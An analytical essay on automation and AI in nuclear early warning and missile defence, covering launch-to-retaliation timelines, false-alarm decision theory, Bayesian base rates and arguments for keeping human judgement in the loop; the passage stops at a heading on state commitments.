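# Automation in nuclear early warning and missile defence, and the role of human judgement

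## How missile warning and missile defence work, and where people decide

A nuclear early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and report whether an attack is under way. Missile defences use many of the same sensors and try to destroy the missiles in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union built both during the Cold War, as they added missiles that could reach another continent in half an hour to bombers that took many hours. Computers have done much of the detecting and tracking since early on, because crews could not do it by hand in the time available. People decide whether to believe a warning and how to respond, though nobody has yet had to judge a true warning of a nuclear missile attack.

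Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version has more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. NC3 must ensure that the forces can always carry out the president's orders (positive control) and that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without such an order (negative control). The Atlantic Council (2024) includes both requirements in its account of NC3, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls them the "always/never rule". Neither requirement covers a president who believes a false alarm, because that president's order would be authentic and the system would carry it out as designed. Protection against this mistake has to come from the warning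 itself and from the people who judge it.

### From launch to retaliation

Official timings are secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct them. Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, drew up a detailed timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. It starts with the launch of a Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

About a minute after a missile is launched, a US satellite detects its hot exhaust in the infrared. The data go at once to several command posts, among them NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. The crews there have about three minutes to judge whether a nuclear missile threatens North America, and by minute four they must state their confidence as none, medium or high.

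Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, explains that STRATCOM's 2011 rulebook divides missile warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens US interests, using features such as its bearing and launch location. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. STRATCOM can adjust the rate of anomalous reports in each task but concedes that it can never eliminate them.

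If the crews report medium or high confidence, officers spend the next five minutes getting the president and whichever advisers they can reach onto a conference call. The Congressional Research Service (2024) names the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those who would take part. They advise the president, who alone decides. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that notification had often failed to reach key advisers in time, both in exercises and in real incidents, and had sometimes left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. At minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, the response options and the civilian deaths each option would cause in Russia, and recommends an option.

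Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight only between minutes ten and fifteen. The American rule of dual phenomenology calls for this second look, so that two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar, should agree before anyone believes a warning. Glare that fools an infrared sensor or a fault in a radar does not affect the other kind of sensor, so both are much less likely to err together than either is alone. Two infrared satellites that view one plume from different angles locate it more accurately than one could, but they rely on the same physics and so share the same weaknesses.

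Accounts differ on how early the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States issues an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. On Blair's timeline, officers have already reached and briefed the president before radar data arrive, and Hays also thinks that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Blair's sequence seems more plausible for an ICBM, since waiting for radar would take up a third of the flight or more before the president heard anything. If so, the briefing begins on infrared data alone, and the rule applies to the later confirmation of the attack.

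The president then has until about minute seventeen to consider the options. Choosing one and confirming their identity with a code takes half a minute. The Pentagon war room needs about two more minutes to send the launch order, which is shorter than a tweet. Crews in underground launch centres check the order's codes, unlock the missiles and transmit the launch signals by minute twenty-two. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads explode at minute twenty-seven.

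On these figures, the last moment at which the crews can still carry out the order in full is nine or ten minutes before impact. Other sources give shorter launch times. Blair himself writes in his article that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts the ICBM launch process at two minutes, and a 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), had Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. These intervals are not all the same (a missile that has left its silo is not yet clear of the blast), but a sequence of five to seven minutes would move the deadline from minute seventeen to between minutes twenty and twenty-two. Estimates of the president's time to weigh the options are still short. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*,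 leaves two or three minutes at best, while Blair's timeline allows seven and his article six or fewer.

This haste is needed only for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. Americans often call this "launch under attack", as Lewis does, but Hays reserves that phrase for a launch after the first detonations. The deadline applies to silo missiles, because they cannot move and an attacker knows where they are. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began. A country with surviving submarines therefore keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if its leader lets the deadline pass.

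Blair estimates that a missile from a submarine on forward patrol can arrive in fifteen minutes, which leaves too little time for the full sequence of briefing, decision and launch. If the last missile leaves its silo nearly ten minutes after the order, the president would have to give that order by about minute five, before the briefing starts. Even if the launch sequence took five minutes, the deadline would be minute ten, just as the briefing ends. Some step has to be shortened, and Blair writes that in some high-threat situations the briefing may last only thirty seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fired from off the coast would be worse still, because he expects them to escape detection for their entire flight.

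Russia's system resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast, decades-old networks, each under a single decision-maker. But Russian leaders have less time to decide, with perhaps seven or eight minutes of radar warning against a missile from a US submarine. China runs a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. It has traditionally planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, although the Pentagon reports a shift towards launch on warning.

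### The same missile through a defence

Missile defence operates within the same half-hour. Sensors track the missile, software distinguishes the warhead from other objects flying with it, a fire-control system assigns interceptors, a person or an automated system gives the order to fire, and the sensors check whether the warhead is still coming. The difficulty of each step depends on the phase of flight.

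The boost phase, when a missile's engines are still burning, lasts four to seven minutes for an ICBM. The exhaust is bright, the missile is still gaining speed, and the warheads and decoys are all still aboard, so one hit destroys them all. It is hard, though, to get an interceptor close enough in time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) examines the proposal to do it from orbit, with satellites that would ram missiles as they climb, and calls this the most contentious element of President Trump's Golden Dome programme. On Blair's timeline, warning crews have until minute four to state their confidence. Because an interceptor also needs time to reach its target, a boost-phase defence would often have to fire before anyone had finished deciding whether there was an attack.

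The midcourse phase, in which the warhead coasts through space for roughly twenty minutes, is the longest. This gives the defence time to think, but the phase also offers an attacker the best conditions for deception, because without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defence has to tell them apart by signs such as how they move or reflect radar. Saltini and colleagues describe a US radar for this work, the AN/TPY-2, which has one mode for detecting rising missiles and another for guiding interceptors towards a descending warhead, with algorithms to separate the warhead from other objects. Some sensors serve both warning and defence. According to Hayes, the upgraded early warning radars in Greenland, California and England both report an attack on North America and supply tracks to the missile defence system. A faulty track from one of them could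 mislead both the crew assessing the warning and the crew firing interceptors.

Defenders usually plan to fire more than one interceptor at each warhead. If a single interceptor hits with probability *h*, and the misses are independent, then *n* interceptors all miss with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, four leave a 1 in 16 chance that the warhead gets through. This calculation fails when the misses share a cause. For example, if the software has mistaken a decoy for the warhead, all four interceptors will head for the decoy. Defenders can save interceptors and collect more sensor data by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed, but they must launch the first early enough to leave time for a second.

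The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about a minute before impact. Air drag slows light decoys more than the heavy warhead, so they no longer hide it. By then the defenders have time to do little except fire, and a battery can protect only the area around it.

### Three decisions and what each error costs

People decide at three points in this sequence. Warning crews judge whether a reported attack is real, defence crews and their commanders decide whether to fire interceptors, and the president decides whether to retaliate. At each point, they can err by acting on a false alarm (a report of an attack when there is none) or by failing to act on a real attack.

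A standard piece of decision theory shows why the same evidence can justify one action and not another. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the cost of acting if it is not, and *M* the extra cost of failing to act if it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The chance of a real attack needed to justify acting is 1 per cent if *M* is 99 times *F*, and 99 per cent if *F* is 99 times *M*.

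For interceptors, the harm from a false alarm (*F*) is normally small, since it amounts to some money and one fewer interceptor in the stock. The harm from a missed attack (*M*) may be the loss of a city. It therefore makes sense to fire on weak evidence, and to let a machine do so if a person would be too slow. But *F* can be large if a salvo at a false target leaves no interceptors for a real second wave, or if the supposed missile is a friendly aircraft and its crew is killed.

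Retaliation turns the ratio round. *F* is now a nuclear strike on a country that had not attacked, and that country would very probably answer in kind. *M* is smaller than it first appears, because retaliation does not stop a single incoming warhead. The cities under attack are lost whether or not the president fires. What waiting puts at risk is the silo missiles, and perhaps the ability to give an order at all: the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that if the president dies before acting, it will be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. That is a serious loss, but surviving submarines limit it, and a mistaken launch has no such limit, since nobody can call the missiles back. (Whether a reputation for firing promptly prevents attacks in the first place is a question about policy beforehand, not about the choice on the day.)

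The harm a warning report could do is hard to judge because it depends on how others respond. STRATCOM's rulebook, as Hayes describes it, sets a different standard for each audience. Warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad follows a doctrine of "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. Strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, has to be "unambiguous". Among the crews who warn forces abroad, missing a missile counts as a "mission failure", while a false report requires a cancellation message. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may drop the second. These looser rules are reasonable for troops who need to take cover. But the same satellites feed both kinds of warning, and Hayes doubts that unambiguous information can realistically be demanded in a crisis.

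A false strategic warning is also harder to retract than the existence of a cancellation message suggests, because it starts the limited time the president has to decide whether to retaliate. Blair uses the term "jamming" to describe how the procedures then press the president to authorise retaliation quickly, as everyone on the call expects. The crew may regard a medium-confidence report as provisional, but by the time it reaches the president it has become a briefing on which targets to strike.

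### Degrees of human control

The usual terms describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it is running. Decision support is software that sorts, assesses or recommends but does not act.

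US nuclear retaliation has humans in the loop, because one person must order it and several others down the chain must authenticate the order. The Soviet Perimeter system went further towards automatic retaliation than anything the United States is known to have built. An air defence battery in automatic mode has a human on the loop, meaning that an operator can in principle stop it, but with a few seconds to impact the operator may not have enough time to do so.

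These labels describe only the final step. According to Saltini and colleagues, software in American nuclear command, control and communications already combines sensor data, characterises the threat, tracks the readiness of the forces, lays out options with their consequences, and composes the launch message once a human has decided. The president still makes the decision, but machines have processed nearly all the information behind it.

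Most of this automation is old. Hays traces it to SAGE, the 1950s air defence network that used large computers to turn radar returns into tracks, and to the first missile warning radars, which filtered clutter automatically. By the 1970s, warning satellites could recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume without human help. These systems are rule-based. Engineers write the criteria, such as raising an alert when a heat signature passes a set threshold, and after an error they can find the rule that produced it. Machine learning derives its criteria from examples. It may find patterns that engineers could not have written down, but it is often hard to explain why it classified a signal as it did, and its reliability depends on how closely a new case resembles the examples.

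Analysts disagree about whether machine learning is already being integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely, and point to agreements under which US nuclear weapons laboratories test commercial AI models. These agreements are weak evidence, since testing a model on research tasks is very different from installing one in a warning centre. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he considered its use in neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems almost certain. His view is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 Senate testimony of STRATCOM's commander, quoted by Hays, that the command will use machine learning to speed up human decisions and sees opportunities to adopt it in "the nuclear systems architecture".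 Hays considers combining sensor data a promising use. Machine learning would then help produce the information given to the crew that has three minutes to state its confidence.

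## What experience people have of nuclear attack, and which judgements need it

Warning crews and leaders have dealt with many false alarms, but never with a true warning of a nuclear missile attack. The only nuclear attacks came in August 1945, when American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Neither attack involved a missile or a nuclear early warning system, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Survivors and investigators learned what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but the attacks gave no one experience in judging nuclear warnings.

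This matters because people normally earn trust in their judgement by making similar judgements many times and finding out whether they were right. Adam Lowther, the editor of a guide to nuclear deterrence, called Prager and Kaptanoglu armchair generals and pointed out that his contributors included real generals, admirals and officials with years of nuclear planning behind them. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that on nuclear war "we are all arm-chair generals, equally lacking in experience". Lowther's contributors do know things that most outsiders don't, such as how the forces and procedures work, but no war ever tested their plans. How much the missing experience matters depends on whether a decision requires knowing how to run a warning system or how to recognise a nuclear attack.

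### What people have experienced instead

False alarms are by far the most common experience people have of nuclear attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe how the American system deals with them. Operators investigate a report from one sensor system in a missile display conference. If a second sensor system confirms the report, they call a threat assessment conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the threat, the president joins a missile attack conference. According to the paper's separate *Appendix and Supplement*, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. In each of those years it held either two threat assessment conferences or none. Barrett and colleagues know of no American missile attack conference.

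Crews have had plenty of practice at finding out why a sensor has raised an alert. Past causes include weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time. Barrett and colleagues assume that finding the cause takes between one and six minutes on average, most probably three and a half. But in Blair's timeline a crew has only about three minutes to state its confidence in the alert, so it might not explain even a typical false alarm in time.

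This practice cannot show whether anyone would recognise a real attack. Every alarm so far has been false, so a crew member who dismissed them all without checking would have been right every time. This history is consistent with both Lowther's claim that the safety systems worked every time and Prager and Kaptanoglu's view that luck deserves part of the credit. The Soviet record is even thinner. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) found almost no documents on accidents and had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that researchers know about the most serious cases.

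Crises are much rarer. US forces spent thirty days at a raised state of alert (DEFCON 3 or 2) during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and went to DEFCON 3 again in October 1973 and on 11 September 2001. In a crisis, leaders can learn how an opponent reacts to pressure and how their own advisers behave under strain. But none of these crises led to a nuclear attack, so they give no example of the signs that come before one.

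Test launches let the sensors observe a real missile. When the US Air Force fires an unarmed Minuteman III from California, the exhaust and the flight look much as they would in a war. Engineers and crews can learn from these tests what a single launch looks like, but not how it would look among hundreds of others while an enemy tries to blind the sensors.

Conventional missile attacks give crews the experience closest to a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recounts that Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. The crews defending against them faced real targets and an enemy trying to get through, and they saw the results within minutes. They had to decide whether to sound the alarm and whether to fire interceptors, but not whether a nuclear war had begun.

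### When to trust an expert's intuition

A crew with three minutes to judge a warning will have to rely partly on intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when intuition can be trusted. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who use it well.

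Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which an expert notices something that matches a pattern in memory and recalls the answer with it. Klein found that fire commanders seldom compared options. They thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

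Such skill requires an environment regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing largely meet both conditions. Picking shares and making long-term political forecasts fail the first, because people have no reliable signs to go on. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* finds the same emphasis on training and feedback in the work of Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist with a much more favourable view of intuition than Kahneman's.

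People's confidence in their own judgement is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals who are skilled at one task often feel just as confident at a related task in which they have no skill.

For a warning crew, telling a missile from sunlight or a faulty chip meets the conditions fairly well, since rocket exhaust follows the laws of physics, alerts are frequent, and crews usually learn the cause within minutes. Deciding whether a missile is part of an attack does not meet them, because the feedback, though quick enough, has always been the same. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Crews could do so after a long run of false alarms, by learning to treat every alarm as false.

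Klein regards the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A crew that knew hundreds of false alarms might well notice that a real attack was different, but a false alarm with a new cause would look different too, so the crew could not recognise an attack from the difference alone. The sensible response to an unusual case is to slow down and think. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* found that the best experts use intuition when they can and deliberate when they must, but a crew with three minutes has little time to deliberate.

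Crews who defend against conventional missiles have a better chance to develop skill. Kahneman and Klein say that warfare, like poker, is very uncertain but regular enough for people to become skilled at it. In a missile war, a crew may face many real attacks and soon learn whether its interceptors hit. The crews who would fire at intercontinental missiles can learn only from tests and exercises.

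The president has had no practice in deciding whether to retaliate, and would probably make the decision only once. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that he distrusted experts' intuition on unique or nearly unique problems. Klein was more willing to consider it, but only as one piece of evidence to be tested against others. Both worried that organisations choose leaders for looking decisive. A successful political career may make a president very confident in their own judgement, even though they have never faced a decision like this.

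Barrett and colleagues faced the same gap when they had to estimate, for their model, the probability that a leader would launch after a false alarm had reached the highest level. For calm periods they had one relevant case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which Russia briefly took for a possible attack. From that case, their formula gives an average probability of one in three. For crises they had no case and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one in two. With so little data behind them, neither figure is much evidence of what leaders would do.

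### Technical, political and moral judgement

A decision to retaliate requires technical judgement about what is in the air and where it will land, political judgement about whether a government has decided to attack and what it is trying to achieve, and moral judgement about what it would be right to do and how great a risk of error is acceptable. In the rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), the probability *p* is estimated using technical and political judgement, while *F* and *M*, which represent how bad each of the two errors would be, depend largely on moral judgement.

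Technical judgement needs little experience of nuclear war, because a missile flies in the same way whether or not its warhead is nuclear. One exception is a large attack, which might come with jamming, decoys and strikes on the sensors. No crew has seen all of these at once. Another is that it may be unclear what a missile carries, even after its launch is detected. The Carnegie Endowment considers this uncertainty greatest for missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and for nuclear and conventional missiles that look alike.

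The lack of experience is most serious for political judgement. Analysts have no case to show them what the days before a nuclear attack look like, but even one or two past nuclear wars might not have helped much. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers, even though the experts had centuries of politics to learn from. Judging whether a government is attacking right now should be easier than forecasting events years away, since the analyst can draw on what its leaders have just said and where its forces are. But analysts have never been able to check such a judgement against a real nuclear attack.

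Even if leaders knew for certain what had happened, they would still need political judgement to decide what it meant. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

Moral judgement depends least on having experienced a nuclear war. A president can know without practice or feedback that it would be terribly wrong to kill millions of people because of a faulty chip. Someone who had seen Hiroshima in 1945 might feel the weight of the decision more, and perhaps decide better. Prager and Kaptanoglu are right that nobody can predict all the consequences of a nuclear war, since famine and the collapse of hospitals and power supplies could kill many people who survived the explosions. But a president should try almost as hard to avoid a mistake that would kill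 tens of millions as one that would kill hundreds of millions. Whether to retaliate against a real attack, when retaliation cannot save the cities already under attack, is a much harder moral question, but experience of an earlier nuclear war would not settle it either.

### How much an alarm proves

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm arrived. People often neglect it. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) warns of this error in the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, where, as in nuclear early warning, nobody has yet confirmed a true case. If real signals are rare enough, even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

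All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, so that the chance of one on any given day, *f*, is 1/365. Suppose also that its chance of detecting a real attack, *d*, is 99 per cent. If *b* is the daily base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm means an attack:

*P* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

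On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million before the alarm, the alarm raises it to about 0.04 per cent, or roughly 1 in 2,800. In a severe crisis, when the chance is already one in a hundred, the same alarm from an equally accurate sensor raises it to about 78 per cent.

A second sensor might also detect 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If both sensors report an attack on an ordinary day, the probability that the attack is real rises to about 26 per cent. That is more than 700 times the probability with one sensor, but the alarm is still probably false.

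The second sensor helps much less if the two sometimes fail together. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that triggers both sensors. The figure for an ordinary day then falls from 26 per cent to about 3 per cent. If the two always fail together, the second sensor adds no information.

| Evidence of attack | Ordinary day (base rate 1 in 1,000,000) | Severe crisis (base rate 1 in 100) |
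|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.04% | 78% |
| Two sensors that err independently | 26% | 99.97% |
| Two sensors, with a shared cause behind 1 false alarm in 100 | 3% | 99.7% |
| Two sensors that always fail together | 0.04% | 78% |

RAND notes that dual phenomenology does not prevent every false alarm. A single cause could plausibly affect the warnings from both sensors. A training tape or a faulty chip can corrupt the computers that handle data from both. A satellite and a radar could also correctly detect the same harmless research rocket and both contribute to a false alarm.

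Whether these probabilities are high enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose that, given the harm each kind of error would do, firing an interceptor requires a probability of attack above 1 per cent, and retaliating requires one above 99 per cent. Warnings from two independent sensors would then justify firing an interceptor even on an ordinary day. A warning from one sensor would fall well short of the threshold for retaliation, even in the crisis. Warnings from two independent sensors in the crisis would pass it, but if one false alarm in ten had a shared cause, the probability would be only 97 per cent.

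Actual procedures have accounted for the base rate, but crudely. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (what analysts believed about the adversary's intentions), and any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could count as one of the two, so a single false alarm from a sensor would then produce high confidence.

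That is the 78 per cent case in the example, but that figure holds only if the crisis is as dangerous as the analysts think. With a base rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the probability drops to 27 per cent. It would drop just as far with ten serious false alarms a year instead of one. Crisis procedures could add to the number of false alarms. According to Blair, NORAD was prepared in a crisis to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

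History only loosely limits estimates of the base rate of nuclear attack. More than 24,000 days have passed since the start of 1960 without a nuclear missile attack. If the risk had been a constant one in 8,000 each day, the chance of such a long run would have been about 5 per cent, so the average daily risk was probably lower. But we cannot tell from the record whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, and a crew cannot learn from it how dangerous a particular day in a crisis is. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them, and discusses how much this further uncertainty should matter when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Someone still has to estimate how likely a particular government is to attack today, and satellites and radar cannot supply that important political estimate.

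Asking more people for the estimate may not improve it. In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalled an experiment in which people guess how many coins are in a jar. The average becomes more accurate as more people guess, but only if they guess independently. Officials on an emergency conference call have all heard the same satellite report and can hear one another, so their later estimates may add little to the first.

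### Machines have the same gap

Software that learns from examples has no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that set the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, raised this problem in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, asking what data anyone could use to train an AI for nuclear war. He also claimed that people cope better than AI with new situations. AI Frontiers agrees that no such training data exist, and adds that even data from conventional wars go out of date, since records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's wars.

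Kahneman and Klein set conditions for algorithms as well as for people. Designers need a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the right answer, confidence that they have chosen the right variables, and little risk that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. A program that detects launches can come close to meeting these conditions, but designers of a program that recognises nuclear attacks have no similar cases to use. Trained only on the real record of alarms, such a program would score best by reporting "no attack" every time, just as a crew member would score best by dismissing every alarm.

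Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued against Scharre in the debate, wanted AI for the narrower work of classifying objects and calculating flight paths faster, which would leave the president more time to decide. This work does not require data from a nuclear war, because test launches, space launches and conventional missile attacks all supply real examples, and engineers can compute the path of a warhead coasting through space from well-understood physics. Engineers can also measure the program's reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than one case in 1,000 wrong, they need to test it on about 3,000 cases and find no errors. Records of real launches and harmless signals could plausibly provide that many cases. Mineiro's reply therefore succeeds for most technical judgement.

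Engineers can simulate thousands of mass attacks with jamming and decoys, but each simulation will follow their own ideas about what the enemy would do. Good results would show that the program can handle the attacks they imagined, but would be weaker evidence of how it would perform in an actual one. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that the data behind an alarm are usually vague and incomplete, and that staff would hardly have time to check the machine's answer. It compares the resulting errors with misdiagnoses by experienced doctors. If anything, this comparison is too favourable, because doctors have usually seen other patients with the disease and often find out later whether they were right.

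Simulation is least useful for estimating the base rate of attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes a Bayesian model in which analysts start from a prior belief and revise it as each signal arrives. This approach suits rare events, but the analysts have to supply the prior themselves. A program trained on simulated cases takes its prior from the share of those cases that contain an attack. If half of them do, it will start from a 50 per cent chance of attack. The alarm that meant a 0.04 per cent chance of attack on an ordinary day would then mean a 99.7 per cent chance, unless someone corrected the program with their own political estimate.

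## The case for leaving the judgement to people, and what states have promised

Paul Scharre wants people to judge a nuclear warning because he expects a nuclear crisis to be unlike anything a machine has handled before. "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't," he said in the debate that Breaking Defense covered. He was especially worried that a system would work well in peacetime, its crew would learn to trust it and stop thinking for themselves, and it would then fail when a crisis created new conditions.

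Scharre's evidence comes from self-driving cars. Their developers have plenty of data, and the cars drive very well in some settings, yet some have driven without warning into concrete barriers, parked cars and fire engines. He thinks that people might tolerate such an error rate on the road, or even in a conventional airstrike, but that nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures".

Self-driving cars show that strange failures can remain even with a great deal of data, but not that people do better. Human drivers kill people too, and no warning crew could promise zero failures. Scharre's "can't" described the AI systems of January 2025, so it becomes less convincing as models get better at unfamiliar problems. His argument that a good peacetime record proves little about a crisis is stronger, though it also applies to a crew's record.

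### What people add

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, propose dividing the work between machines, which are often better at precision and speed, and people, who are often better at understanding the wider context. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a computer's report of an American attack, partly because it showed suspiciously few missiles. Recognising that the number was suspicious required knowing the purpose of a first strike, which no sensor could detect.

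Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* adds two American cases. In October 1962 nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy. The commentary attributes his caution to what he had seen of combat in the Second World War and to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before. In November 1983 Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in which crews put dummy warheads on aircraft. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised what the Soviets were reacting to and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. According to Brookings, a machine trained on the doctrine of the time might well have chosen to attack in 1962, and would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert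 in 1983.

Nobody can test that, because no such machine existed. The Cuban case is also partly evidence against human judgement, since the advisers who wanted air strikes were human and were following the same doctrine that the commentary warns a machine might follow. Kennedy had days to overrule them, while a warning crew has about three minutes. The historical record is also subject to selection bias, because if someone had misjudged a crisis and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Brookings concedes that people may not always show restraint and that a very good AI might sometimes do better.

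Another argument is that people have something to lose and a machine does not. A president who orders retaliation can expect millions of deaths, perhaps including their own family's. Fear makes people hesitate, which is usually the safer mistake when deciding whether to retaliate. But a leader may also fear losing the silo missiles, or dying before giving an order, and that fear would push them to launch sooner.

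The argument from responsibility is that a person must answer for the decision. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) held that weighing military advantage against harm to civilians remains a human commander's duty. It also said that a human "can and should be held accountable" for the development, testing, use and behaviour of any autonomous weapon. Russia rejects much of the Western vocabulary on this subject, but it also regards the human decision-maker as responsible for a decision to use force.

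Accountability alone does not require a person at the final step, because a commander can be accountable for switching on an autonomous weapon without approving each shot. After a nuclear war there might also be no court or electorate to hold anyone to account. This leaves the moral claim that millions of people should not be killed unless at least one person has decided to do it. That claim would hold even if a machine judged warnings more accurately than people do, but it applies much more to the decision to retaliate than to the reading of a satellite image.

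### What untrained people could still do

One objection is that people are untrained for nuclear war too, so a crew's feeling that "this one is real" has no record of success. Defenders of human judgement therefore have to argue that people are better than machines at noticing when the evidence makes no sense and at explaining it with knowledge from elsewhere, rather than that people would recognise a nuclear attack. Petrov used what he knew about strategy and unreliable equipment, and Perroots used what he knew about how exercises look to the other side. Neither needed to have seen a nuclear attack to do this. The argument is plausible for political judgement but much weaker for telling a missile from sunlight, because engineers can test software thoroughly on that task.

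Some also argue that a puzzled person will hold back. Designers could give software the same default, so people have an advantage only if they are better than software at noticing when they are puzzled. People may also be less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, because one officer may doubt what another believes, while every copy of a program fails on the same input. That advantage shrinks when all the officers are watching the same screen or listening to the same conference call.

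Depp and Scharre don't think a human in the loop is enough. People often defer to machines, and it is unrealistic, in their view, to expect someone who has watched a machine for hours to suddenly notice that it has failed and take over. They want militaries to decide deliberately what people should do, so that operators are more than a backup for cases the software can't handle. For the warning crew, that would mean examining the evidence themselves as it came in, which would take up some of the minutes automation was supposed to save.

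Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in June 2026 and reported little change in the Pentagon's priorities. They wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work had continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3. They also saw modest progress in diplomacy. In 2024 they had hoped that China would endorse human control of nuclear weapons. By 2026 it had done so, and they called its agreement a "valuable first step", with much still to do.

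The commander of US nuclear forces gives a different impression. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes his statement to Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse "vast data streams". Both accounts can be true, since the Pentagon may give nuclear AI a low priority while STRATCOM's staff use it every day. Software that analyses data can influence a warning without anyone having decided that it should.

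### What the promises cover

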